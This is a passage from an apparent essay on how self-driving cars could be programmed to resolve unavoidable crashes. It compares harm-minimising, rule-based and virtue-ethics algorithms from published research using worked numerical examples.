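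Exact ties will be rare when harm is a calculated number, but near-ties may be common. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an AV carrying three people at 15 m/s can hit another car, a pedestrian or a wall. Hitting the wall gives a harm score of 15.8 for the AV, and hitting the pedestrian gives a score of 15.7 for the pedestrian, but nobody could estimate injuries precisely enough to make that difference meaningful.

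A sensible precaution would be to brake in a straight line unless another manoeuvre is clearly better. But a large gap between two costs is not enough to show that. In Pickering and Burnham's case, the corrected costs are 834 and 476, yet 5 cm of crumpling would make them equal. The software would have to check whether plausible errors in its input distances and speeds would change its decision.

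### The helmeted motorcyclist

Suppose the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmet makes a severe injury less likely, so a car that minimises harm will hit the rider who wears it. Goodall raised this and similar objections in 2014. In a severe collision, the car would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating. In both cases, it would shift the risk from people who had not paid for safety to people who had. If it measured harm in money, it would hit the cheaper vehicle.

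Part of the objection, as Evans and colleagues put it, is that a car that targets riders with helmets discourages riders from wearing them, which makes the roads more dangerous overall. A utilitarian can accept this and program the car to ignore helmets, because that leads to less harm in the long run. However, the incentive is probably tiny. Judging by Waymo's figures, dilemmas ending in serious injury are very rare, and only a few of them would involve two motorcyclists. A helmet protects its wearer in every other crash, so few riders would stop wearing one for this reason.

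The complaint about fairness is harder to answer because it remains even if nobody changes their behaviour. The helmeted rider has followed safety advice, and the car would hit them because of it. Sparing the helmeted rider instead is no better. Evans and colleagues object that this would unfairly target people who break the law and in effect punish them.

They suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out altogether, despite their clear effect on injury. That seems the best reply, but the car will then sometimes hit the rider it would hurt more, so it no longer strictly minimises harm. The reply is also hard to apply consistently. Under Pickering and Burnham's formula, a car is more likely to steer its occupants into a barrier if it crumples less, so buyers of a car that the model rates as safer would bear more of the impacts. To avoid that, the designer would also have to ignore the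 car's crash protection, and the model could then hardly estimate harm to occupants at all.

### Whose harm counts, and for how much?

Pickering and Burnham value everyone equally and ignore age. Valuing everyone equally can still put some people at greater risk, because people differ in how easily they are hurt. Goodall quotes the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, who compared drivers in similar crashes. A woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver was twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that estimated deaths as accurately as possible would use these differences and steer towards young, sober men because they are more likely to survive.

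A designer could also define harm as years of life lost instead of deaths. Suppose the 20-year-old can expect 60 more years and the 70-year-old 15. Even with three times the risk of dying, the older person would lose fewer expected years (3 × 15 = 45 against 60), so the car would now steer towards the 70-year-old.

A German government ethics commission on automated driving would rule out both. Evans and colleagues quote its ban on "any distinction based on personal features", which covers age, gender and physical or mental constitution. A car can comply by using the same injury-risk curve for every pedestrian. This makes its injury estimates less accurate, but as the earlier discussion of sensors showed, the car could seldom have identified these features reliably.

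Evans and colleagues also reject adding harm across people. In their example, the scores for the wall and the pedestrian are nearly equal if the AV counts as one unit. If each of its three passengers counts separately, the wall's score rises to about 47 while the pedestrian's stays at 15.7, so a car that added up harm would hit the pedestrian. Their own rule compares the claims of individuals, so three moderate injuries cannot outweigh one grave injury by number alone. But numbers do seem to matter when the injuries are equally bad. Most people would think it wrong to hit twenty pedestrians to spare one.

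A utilitarian might not want cars to minimise harm in a crash. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, points out that people may be afraid to ride in a car that could sacrifice them. If more people give up driving because self-driving cars protect their passengers, total deaths may fall. This is plausible if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers and dilemmas are as rare as they appear to be, because a small increase in use would save more people than the best crash rule.

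### People who were in no danger

In another of Nyholm's examples, a car carrying five people is about to hit a heavy obstacle, which will kill them all. It can save them by swerving onto the pavement, but this will kill one pedestrian. A car programmed to minimise deaths would swerve, killing someone who was in no danger until it turned. Likewise, the car in Pickering and Burnham's case would have missed the two people if it had stayed on course.

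Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose argument Nyholm summarises, defend harm minimisation by appealing to self-interest. Before a crash, nobody knows what part they will play in it. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a one-in-six chance of dying if the car swerves, and a five-in-six chance if it does not. Everyone therefore has a selfish reason to want all cars to minimise harm.

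The argument works only if people face roughly the same mix of risks. Someone who walks everywhere would bear the danger of swerving cars without ever being among the five passengers. Hübner and White object that Gogoll and Müller overlook how far each person is involved in a risky traffic situation, which should affect that person's rights. Nyholm objects more generally that people will want to know after a crash which moral value justified it, and that an appeal to everyone's self-interest does not provide one.

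A designer could try to meet the objection within the formula by giving extra weight to harm to uninvolved people. If harm to the pedestrian counts six times as much, the car stays on course and the five passengers die, but with seven passengers it would swerve again. However large the weight, enough passengers will outweigh it. If the pedestrian has a right not to be used in this way, the car needs a prohibition that applies regardless of the total harm.

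## What does a car that follows moral rules do?

Deontology forbids certain acts regardless of the total harm. Several research teams have written such prohibitions into crash software and called them "deontological" or "Kantian", after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. The programs have little in common beyond the names. In the same emergency, one program hits a pedestrian, while another would avoid the pedestrian without hurting anyone.

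One example shows how the rules differ. A car travelling at 20 m/s has a pedestrian 20 m ahead. With the tyres from the earlier examples, it needs 25 m to stop, but it can move almost 4 m sideways while braking over those 20 m. There is a barrier to its right, but the lane to its left is empty, so the car can avoid the collision by steering into that lane. In a second version, a bystander stands in the left lane, and every manoeuvre ends in an impact.

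### One label, several algorithms

The simplest rule is to brake and never change course. Pickering and Burnham call a car that follows this rule "deontological" and compare it with their harm-minimising car. The deontological car hits the pedestrian in both versions of the scene. Pickering and Burnham also varied the number of pedestrians on the other path from none to four, and this car would drive into the barrier even with none there.

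In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) use the same rule and call it Kantian. Their program takes over when braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and either holds the course or swerves left or right. They wrote 200 crash scenarios and labelled the correct action in each, once for a utilitarian car and once for a Kantian one. The utilitarian label is a swerve in 140 scenarios, while the Kantian label is "maintain course" in all 200.

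The same paper contains a second Kantian rule, which is incompatible with the first. It is an optional term in the reward that the program learns from:

penalty = −100 if the car swerves and hits at least one pedestrian, and 0 otherwise

Mbrice and colleagues leave this term switched off by default. When it is on, it works as a veto, because they set the penalty higher than any reward the program could otherwise earn. It doesn't rank the options it leaves open. In the first version of the scene, moving into the empty lane scores 0, and so does driving into the pedestrian ahead. Hitting the barrier also scores 0, since the penalty counts only pedestrians. Other parts of the reward, including a model of what human raters prefer, have to break the tie. With a bystander on the left, moving left scores −100 and the other two options remain tied.

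A car can also put people outside it first. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, ranks eight concerns differently for each of five moral theories. The Kantian ranking starts with not harming people outside the vehicle. Harming as few people as possible comes next, followed by protecting the passengers. The algorithm works as follows:

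1. If the left is free, steer left. Otherwise, if the right is free, steer right.
2. If there are pedestrians on only one side, steer to the other.
3. If there are pedestrians on both sides, take the direction with the fewest.
4. If there are no pedestrians on either side but both are blocked, take the direction with the lower severity score, which depends on the type of crash and the type of object.

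This car moves into the empty lane. When the bystander is in that lane, step 2 sends the car into the barrier. Millan Blanquel explains the ranking by saying that people outside the car have value as persons and that the car should not use them as means. But the same is true of the passengers, so it is hard to see why a Kantian would rank them lower. The thesis also has an altruist agent, whose algorithm differs only at step 3, where it compares just the left and the right.

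Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose three ranked rules. A car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to obey the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless that is the only way to obey the first two. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, call these rules the "Three Laws of AVs". A car following them also moves left if the lane is empty and hits the barrier if the lane is occupied. It needs to classify objects but not predict injuries, and Gerdes and Thornton thought the sensors of the time made that classification feasible.

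Neither of these cars is programmed to account for how badly the barrier would hurt its passengers. As in the earlier comparison, the car would hit the pedestrian ahead at 32 km/h if it braked in a straight line, or the barrier at about 44 km/h if it swerved. By the injury-risk curves that Porav and Newman used, the pedestrian's risk of death is about 1.8%. If the barrier brought the car to a complete stop, the risk to each occupant would be about 2.2%, or 9% in total for four people. A utilitarian car would therefore brake in a straight line, unlike the two rule-following cars.

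### Constraints and costs

The ranked list states what the car should avoid. Gerdes and Thornton also explain how to build such rules into a trajectory planner. Their starting point is an ordinary cost function for following a path smoothly:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The designer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂. A larger C₂ gives gentler steering but lets the car drift further from the path. A cost function allows each goal to be traded off against the others, so Gerdes and Thornton compare it to consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judges actions by their outcomes. They compare deontology to a constraint, which rules out some paths entirely. The mathematics is the same whether the constraint is moral or physical, such as the limit on tyre grip.

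A designer could try to get the same effect by weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a change of steering angle. Gerdes and Thornton object that such unequal weights can make the optimisation numerically unstable, so that the car makes abrupt or extreme movements. They also object that the weights hide the designer's real priority, which is to avoid a collision however sharply the car has to steer.

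Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, and the optimiser then has no solution. The usual remedy is a "soft constraint", which holds as long as some path satisfies it and otherwise becomes a very high cost. The car first discards every path that breaks a rule, then takes the remaining path with the lowest cost. If no paths remain, it takes the one whose violations have the lowest cost.

The car's choice depends on which rules the designer made absolute. If hitting a person, hitting an object and crossing the lane line are all strictly forbidden, the car has no permitted path even when the next lane is empty. If crossing the line only carries a penalty, the car moves left into the empty lane. With the bystander in that lane, every path breaks a rule against collisions, so the car takes the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for hitting a person, 10 for hitting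 an object and 1 for crossing the line. The totals are then 1,000 for going straight ahead, 1,001 for moving left and 10 for hitting the barrier, so the car hits the barrier.

| Rule | Left lane empty | Bystander in left lane |
|---|---|---|
| Never change course (Pickering and Burnham; labels of Mbrice and colleagues) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the pedestrian |
| Never swerve into a person (penalty of Mbrice and colleagues) | Three-way tie | Tie between pedestrian and barrier |
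| Protect people outside first (Millan Blanquel) | Moves left | Hits the barrier |
| Ranked list (Gerdes and Thornton) | Moves left | Hits the barrier |
| Constraints in an optimiser (Gerdes and Thornton) | Moves left, if the lane line is a cost | Hits the barrier, if people have the largest weight |

With these weights, hitting two people would carry a penalty of 2,000. A car that adds up violations starts minimising the total penalty as soon as it can't follow all its rules. Gerdes and Thornton accept this and call the result a hybrid. Under a strict ranking, however, hitting one pedestrian and hitting five both break the first rule, and the list gives no basis for choosing between them.

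The choice between constraint and cost also matters in ordinary traffic. In a simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it, but if they are soft constraints, it goes round the obstacle. Gerdes and Thornton concluded that avoiding collisions should be a constraint and traffic law a cost, since human drivers also weigh traffic law against other aims. Gerdes later took a stricter view in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote. The paper would let a car break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.

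### Does swerving use anyone as a means?

Kant held that people must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. Mbrice and colleagues use this principle to justify both of their rules, and say that a car that swerves into a pedestrian "instrumentalizes" that pedestrian.

This seems to be a mistake. You use someone as a means when your plan relies on them to work. The bystander in the left lane is like the one man on the track in Foot's tram case, whose death the driver foresees but does not need. In the footbridge case, by contrast, a person can stop a runaway trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it, so the plan depends on his body being there. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a Kantian paper on self-driving cars, reports that about 90% of people would turn the tram in Foot's case and about 90% would refuse to push the man.

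The −100 penalty does not depend on whether the car uses the person it hits. It applies to a car that swerves into the bystander, whom the car does not use. It would not apply to a car that held its course into Keeling's skidding motorcyclist to deflect him from a crowd, although that car would be using him. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard separates two questions that the penalty conflates: whether an agent does harm or merely allows it, and whether the harm is strictly intended or a side effect.

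A Kantian could reply that one can wrong a person without using them. The bystander was safe until the car turned, and turning puts them in danger for somebody else's benefit. This is a serious objection, but it rests on a right not to be put in danger, which the pedestrian ahead presumably has too. The objection also doesn't apply when the lane is empty.

Kant's other famous test, that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, does not support a duty to stay on course either. Everyone could follow either "hold your lane" or "move into an empty lane if that saves someone", and it is hard to imagine a reasonable person preferring the first. The label "maintain course" in all 200 scenarios looks like a convenient simplification rather than a consequence of Kant's theory.

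### Doing harm through a program

Another defence of staying on course is that a car that swerves does harm, while one that only brakes allows harm. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* illustrates the distinction with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and he can pass only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob must not push the boulder in the first case but may drive on in the second, although only one of the two men can survive in each.

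In Woollard's analysis, someone does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts links their behaviour to it. These are mostly facts about what happens rather than what fails to happen. In one case, Bob pushes the boulder, and it rolls and hits Victor. In the other, Bob's only connection with the death is that his car was not in the way.

If the same analysis applies to cars, a car that stays on course and hits a pedestrian does harm rather than merely allowing it. The chain from the car's motion to the collision is as unbroken as if it had swerved into the bystander, so the car is in the position of Foot's tram driver. A car would merely allow harm if, for example, it could have blocked a runaway truck but did not.

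However, Woollard argues that the distinction may not apply to cars unchanged, because the machine acts at the moment of the crash, while the humans involved acted long before. Whether it applies depends partly on why the distinction matters. Some philosophers think it matters because a victim's right not to be interfered with is stronger than any right to be helped. That reason may also apply to a person hit by a machine. Samuel Scheffler argues instead that people need the distinction to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. It is unclear how that would apply to a car.

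Woollard's own account draws on both the victim and the agent, so the answer also depends on what kinds of cars people build, how they think of a car's behaviour, and what they expect of makers and owners in return for permission to use the roads. These matters are unsettled, and Woollard thinks there may be no definite answer until people agree on new conventions.

A decision that a programmer makes in advance can still be a decision to allow harm rather than to do it. If a programmer deliberately left out a routine for shielding pedestrians from runaway trucks, few people would say that the programmer had killed a pedestrian whom a truck then hit. So even if the programmer who writes "hold the course" acts as deliberately as the one who writes "swerve", it does not follow that every harm in software is something done. However, deciding in advance to run someone over does not make it an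 omission.

### Keeping some places safe

In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) gives a better argument against swerving into people. He thinks a car should leave its path only if doing so puts no one else at risk. This is close to the rule behind the −100 penalty, but he does not base it on Kant. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one.

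In his main example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One correctly judges that she has time to get past the approaching car and runs. Five follow her without looking properly and are still in the car's lane when it arrives. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the woman who ran first, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

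Almost everyone thinks that swerving onto the pavement is worse than the other swerve, though the two would be equally good if the only aim were to minimise casualties. Lawlor's explanation is that pavements, crossings and traffic islands are safe spaces, which should stay safe even when a car could save more lives by entering one. He extends this protection to anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be, including the woman who had got clear of the car's lane. A car that swerved to minimise casualties would hit her to avoid the five who ran after her, so they would in effect get her killed.

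The five were also careless, but Lawlor prefers not to rely on fault. In another of his examples, a freak gust blows two pedestrians into the road. A car could hardly tell whether someone had stepped, been blown or been pushed into its path, but it can more easily tell a pavement from a road. His rule requires judgement in less clear cases, such as a bystander in the middle of the next lane, and he accepts that the answer may depend on the country's traffic law.

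D'Amato and colleagues derive a similar rule from the legal duty of care, which requires taking reasonable care not to injure other road users. A car owes this duty to each of them, and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said the car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it. If a cyclist cuts in front of the car, it should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, but it should not swerve into a driver who is obeying the law.

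That principle helps less when nobody created the conflict, as when a tree has fallen on the road. It also doesn't settle whether the car should hit the barrier. D'Amato and colleagues let a car break the traffic code to prevent a greater harm, but they count any collision as harm, regardless of severity. On a literal reading, hitting the barrier only swaps one collision for another. Their rule protects the bystander but doesn't settle how much danger the passengers should bear for the pedestrian.

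The obvious objection to both proposals is that five people may die so that one can live. Gerdes replies in the Stanford HAI interview that nobody can predict the outcome of a crash well enough to make that calculation. His reply works only when the numbers are close. Lawlor's argument is stronger because it would hold even if the car could predict exactly how many people would die. People can protect themselves by staying where they are supposed to be, but only if cars do not treat those places as escape routes. People disagree about whether that protection is worth four more deaths in a particular case, but such cases are rare, so the overall loss of life seems relatively small.

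### When rules conflict

Goodall warned that any list of moral rules will be incomplete, and Li and colleagues make the same point about complex traffic. Even a complete list may contain rules that a car cannot obey together, or one that it cannot obey at all.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics have this last problem. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders and the Third to protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with a higher law. *Crashing Into the Unknown*, a law article on crash algorithms, raises the question of what a car that follows these laws would do when harm to someone is unavoidable. Every manoeuvre would break the First Law, and ranking the laws doesn't help because the conflict is within a single law.

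Gerdes and Thornton wrote their ranked list to avoid some of these difficulties. It refers to collisions instead of harm, so the car does not have to predict injuries. It also has no clause about inaction, so the car does not have to intervene in other people's accidents. The ranking settles any conflict between hitting a person and hitting a thing. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Andrea Censi and colleagues, takes a more general version of this approach. D'Amato and colleagues describe it as formalising how to set priorities among conflicting traffic rules.

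Ranked lists still have two weaknesses. They give no way to choose between two options that break the same rule, such as hitting a pedestrian ahead or a bystander to the left when the right is blocked. They also don't account for severity, so a car that followed the list strictly would hit an oncoming truck head-on to avoid brushing a cyclist at walking pace.

Gerdes and Thornton concede a milder version of the second point, that a minor injury to a pedestrian might harm society less than serious property damage. They reply that such collisions should be very rare, and that society might accept some poor outcomes in return for cars that clearly put human life first. This reply is convincing for property damage but not for the truck case, where the passengers' lives are at stake. A designer could apply the first rule only above a certain impact speed. The car would then need a rough estimate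 of harm after all, though a much simpler one than a utilitarian car needs.

Kant denied that real duties can conflict, and standard systems of deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, also rule out being obliged both to do something and not to do it. On this view, the tram driver's dilemma must be an illusion. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* instead treats consistency as a requirement the law must meet. The driver has a strict legal duty not to kill the one person and a strict legal duty not to kill each of the five. Nobody can obey both, so it would be unjust to enforce either as it stands, and the law has to be revised to remove the conflict.

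The paper also questions Foot's answer that the driver should do the least injury. If justice forbids violating one person's rights to save five lives, it is not obvious why it should allow violating one person's rights to avoid violating five people's. A legislature could settle this either way, but someone has to do so before the car is on the road. The car also needs a default for conflicts that nobody foresaw. Braking in its lane is the obvious candidate, because it does not require the car to determine whose claim is stronger.

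## Can virtue ethics be written as a decision rule?

A utilitarian car ranks manoeuvres by expected harm, and a rule-following car discards the forbidden ones. Virtue ethics is mainly a theory about what sort of person to be, so it supplies neither a quantity to minimise nor a list of forbidden acts. Researchers have tried to work around this by training programs to behave like good people, or by adding a term for character to a formula. So far none seems to have tested the result in a simulated car crash.

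### Why one act is not enough

Stenseke (2022) argues in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* that utilitarianism and deontology each translate into a procedure a program can follow, but virtue ethics has no obvious equivalent, because a program can't look up or calculate "character" or "practical wisdom". Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle thought that young people lack it, because it comes from experience of particular cases as well as from general principles.

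The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse comes closer to a rule by judging an action right if a virtuous person would do it. She also derives instructions from the names of the virtues, such as "do what is just". These instructions give some guidance, but a programmer still has to work out what a just driver would do in a given emergency.

In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, a bystander in the left lane and a barrier on the right. It is hard to say which of the three a virtuous driver would hit, but easier to say that such a driver would have slowed down earlier. With the same brakes, a car travelling at 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) would have stopped in about 19 m and hit nobody. Much of what virtue ethics can contribute to road safety concerns habits like this, which can't be instilled by a rule that applies only in the last half-second before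 a collision.

### Learning from good drivers

A program might learn what a good driver would do by watching good drivers, even if nobody can write it down. Stenseke describes a formal model of this by Govindarajulu and colleagues. The learner observes other agents and approves of actions that lead to results it wanted. An agent who repeatedly earns this approval becomes an exemplar. The learner then generalises from what the exemplar does in a certain type of situation and acts the same way.

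Berberich and Diepold (2018) suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. If careful drivers regularly lose a few seconds to give cyclists more room, the program would infer that they place a high priority on not passing close, and a trajectory planner could use that priority. Stenseke finds the proposal promising but too short on technical detail to build.

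Someone also has to choose the exemplars, and people disagree about who is virtuous. Recordings of careful drivers will contain very few unavoidable collisions, partly because careful drivers avoid the situations that lead to them, and those few will mostly show reflexes. A car could learn from the recordings how to avoid dangerous situations, but it would have to extrapolate to decide what to do in an unavoidable collision.

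Bauer, another writer on machine ethics, objects that a program that learns by imitation will be only as virtuous as the people it imitates. If they give way less often to some groups of pedestrians, so will the car. Stenseke replies that a student can surpass a teacher, or learn from a bad one how not to behave. People can do this, but they need some standard for judging the teacher, and imitation alone doesn't provide one.

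A more basic objection is that even a perfect copy of virtuous behaviour is not virtue. A good person brakes for a child out of concern for the child, and the car has no such concern. The usual reply is that people also acquire virtue by practice. The philosopher Julia Annas compares it to learning the piano, which starts with copying a teacher, so a trait can begin as imitation and still become a virtue. But Annas has in mind intelligent practice, which enables a pianist to do things a recording of her can't, such as playing unfamiliar pieces and noticing her own mistakes.

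For self-driving cars, this dispute matters most in unfamiliar situations. Hursthouse's test requires only that the car do what a virtuous person would do, so the car could act rightly without caring about anyone. But if it has only copied good drivers in ordinary traffic, its record there is weak evidence of what it will do in a crash unlike anything in its training.

### Training character in a simulated world

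Stenseke built what the paper presents as the first working "artificial virtuous agents". They live in BridgeWorld, a simulation without cars. A hundred agents share a central island and must cross bridges to find food on the islands around it. They sometimes fall into the water, and they starve if they run out of food. An agent can ask others where the food is, beg for food or call for rescue.

Each agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), and each virtue is a number between −1 and +1. This follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. An agent with courage near −1 is a coward, and one near +1 is reckless. The agents learn as follows:

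1. Someone falls in and calls for help. The strength of the current is a random number between −1 and +1, say 0.1.
2. An agent with courage of 0.3 attempts a rescue, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. At this strength the attempt has a 45% chance of success, and if it fails, both agents drown.
3. The agent checks whether the action brought it closer to its goal, which Stenseke sets in advance. If the goal is praise and others praise the attempt, courage rises by 0.1.
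4. If the goal is the agent's own survival, the attempt counts against it, and courage falls by 0.1.

In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of more successful agents with the same goal. The table gives death rates on Stenseke's scale, averaged over ten runs of 1,000 cycles each.

| Goal | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Own survival | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise from others | 2.22 | 2.29 |
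| Mix of selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |

Agents with mixed goals had a death rate 25% lower than agents that did not learn. For agents that sought praise, the rate was only 10% lower, partly because praise encouraged hopeless rescues. Copying raised the death rate of selfish agents by about a third, because they copied the agents that were most successful at being selfish. Imitation seems to amplify whatever standard the learner uses to choose whom to copy.

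The agents learn from outcomes, so this approach could be seen as consequentialism under another name. Stenseke answers that outcomes only guide the learning, and that the agent's character then produces the action. The program does work differently, but the same procedure trained the selfish agents, so the procedure doesn't make a trait a virtue. The designer determines which traits count as virtues by choosing the goal, and a designer who chose "fewest deaths" would be training something very close to a utilitarian car. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), by Vishwanath and colleagues, likewise holds that something besides the reward must motivate virtuous behaviour.

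Each situation in BridgeWorld also calls on only one virtue, and Stenseke acknowledges that the model ignores conflicts between virtues. Those conflicts make crash decisions hard. In an unavoidable collision, compassion for the pedestrian may favour steering into the barrier, while loyalty to the passenger favours braking in the lane.

### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model began as a theory of how people make moral judgements. Dubljević and Racine proposed in 2014 that people react separately to a person's character and intentions, to the deed and to its consequences, and then combine the three reactions. These three parts draw on virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism respectively. The model predicts, for instance, that people will accept a broken rule more readily if the person who broke it meant well and the result was good.

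In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević (2020) argues that cars could use the same structure. The main example is a terrorist attack in which five people drive a truck into pedestrians and then straight at AVs. An AV that must hit either the truck or a pedestrian will hit the pedestrian if it counts lives. Under the ADC model, cars would report the truck's behaviour to each other and tag it as hostile. The five attackers would then no longer outweigh a pedestrian, and empty AVs might block the road. Dubljević suggests adapting the transponders that armed forces use to tell friend from foe.

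The example shows a weakness in simply counting lives, but tagging people is dangerous because a driver who has had a seizure may look just like an attacker. Dubljević suggests an extra tag for malfunctioning vehicles, but this would not help if the truck were working properly.

The "agent" in this example is also the truck's occupants, whom the car is judging, whereas virtue ethics is mainly concerned with the character of whoever is acting. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the car itself. It treats an AV's goals and driving style, such as how it accelerates, brakes and behaves at junctions, as a rough equivalent of character.

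### One crash, worked through

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, suggest giving each component a number from 0 to 1, along with a weight. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which the highest score wins:

score = (agent weight × agent score) + (deed weight × deed score) + (consequence weight × consequence score)

Neither team has turned the model into a crash algorithm, so the weights and scores in this example are illustrative. The weights come from surveys in which people read or watched stories about human drivers and rated what the driver did from 1 to 10. Among Pflanzer and colleagues' 274 philosophers, obeying a traffic rule instead of breaking it raised the rating by 2.73 points, a good outcome raised it by 1.08, and good character raised it by about 2.1, a figure inferred from their statistics. Cecchini and colleagues showed similar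 scenes to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. Good character raised the students' personal ratings by 3.27 points, obeying the rule by 0.88 and a good outcome by 0.73. The weights for agent, deed and consequence, scaled to add up to 1 and rounded to the nearest 0.05, are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for the philosophers, and 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 for the students.

Suppose the car with a pedestrian ahead, a bystander on the left and a barrier on the right carries one passenger. By the injury-risk curves used earlier, braking in a straight line gives the pedestrian a 1.8% risk of death, swerving left gives the bystander a 5.1% risk, and hitting the barrier gives the passenger a 2.2% risk. The consequence score is 1 for the lowest risk and 0 for the highest, and scales linearly in between.

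The deed scores 1 if the car brakes in its lane, 0.5 if it swerves into the barrier, and 0 if it swerves into the bystander. To score the agent, suppose that a driver of good character would rather accept danger than pass it on to someone else. Swerving into the barrier then scores 1, braking in the lane 0.5, and swerving into the bystander 0.

| Manoeuvre | Agent | Deed | Consequence | Total (philosophers' weights) | Total (students' weights) |
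|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, hit pedestrian | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.675 |
| Swerve left, hit bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve right, hit barrier | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.755 | 0.885 |

For the barrier, the philosophers' weights give 0.35 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.755. The car brakes and hits the pedestrian with these weights, but steers into the barrier with the students' weights.

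The agent score is the hardest to defend. A human driver who steers into a barrier is brave because she risks her own life, but the car would risk its passenger's. If the agent score for steering into the barrier drops to 0.5 for that reason, the option's total under the students' weights falls to 0.56, and the car brakes instead.

The surveys also suggest that a weighted sum is the wrong formula. In Pflanzer and colleagues' data, a good outcome added about 2.1 points when the driver was good but only 0.8 when the driver was bad. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases. However, the stories describe errands that end in a minor accident at worst, not a fatal crash, and some of the bad drivers are extreme characters, such as an abusive parent.

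Dubljević expects the objection that describing how people judge does not show how they ought to judge, and replies that the model draws on the intuitions behind all three major theories, so critics should have to show what is wrong with it. But people's judgements may not be stable enough for a car to copy. Cecchini and colleagues also surveyed 457 professional ethicists. Those who watched video clips rated obeying the traffic rule 1.66 points higher than breaking it, while those who read the same stories as text rated obeying it 1.37 points lower than breaking it.

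### Augmented utilitarianism

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, include character in a goal function, a formula that scores how desirable each option is. Their framework, augmented utilitarianism, considers the agent, the action and the outcome, much as the ADC model does, and adds an "experiencer", who represents the society whose values the car should follow. They want engineers to write the goal function explicitly and to use neural networks mainly for tasks such as recognising objects. Contrary to Stenseke's assumption, they also state that virtue ethics "cannot be applied to sub-symbolic AI", meaning learned networks, but their only justification is that this is true by definition.

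A follow-up, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, gives the simplest form of the function:

U(x) = sum over all attributes of wᵢ × uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, Aᵢ is an attribute such as physical harm, uᵢ converts the attribute into a value, and wᵢ is its weight. To find out which attributes matter, the team asked 100 people recruited on a university campus to rate each one from 1 to 5 in a series of traffic scenarios. In life-or-death scenarios, the average rating was 4.61 for physical harm and 2.42 for the legality of the car's action.

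The framework is supposed to include virtue ethics through the agent, but the attributes listed under "agent (car)" are arrival time and the cost of repairing the car. The team later added energy efficiency, which some participants had suggested. None of these is a character trait. Arrival time and repair cost were also rated near the bottom in life-or-death scenarios, at 1.99 and 2.01. If the weights followed these ratings, the agent would have little influence in a crash. In practice, the framework is a utilitarian formula with added terms for law and fairness.

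### Missing crash tests

Nobody appears to have published a simulation that reports injuries or deaths for a car following a virtue-ethics rule. Neither Mbrice and colleagues nor Millan Blanquel included virtue ethics among the theories they programmed. Dubljević wrote in 2020 that the ADC model still needed testing in simulation. Six years later, Cecchini and colleagues still list turning it into an algorithm as future work. The closest results are the death rates from BridgeWorld, which cover drowning and starvation rather than car collisions.

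The work on actual vehicle control that comes closest to virtue ethics is a design by Thornton and colleagues, which Stenseke describes. It combines costs and constraints, as Gerdes and Thornton do, but adjusts their weights to the vehicle's social role. For example, an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light. The design borrows the old idea that virtues depend on one's function, but Stenseke points out that it includes no character traits or learning.

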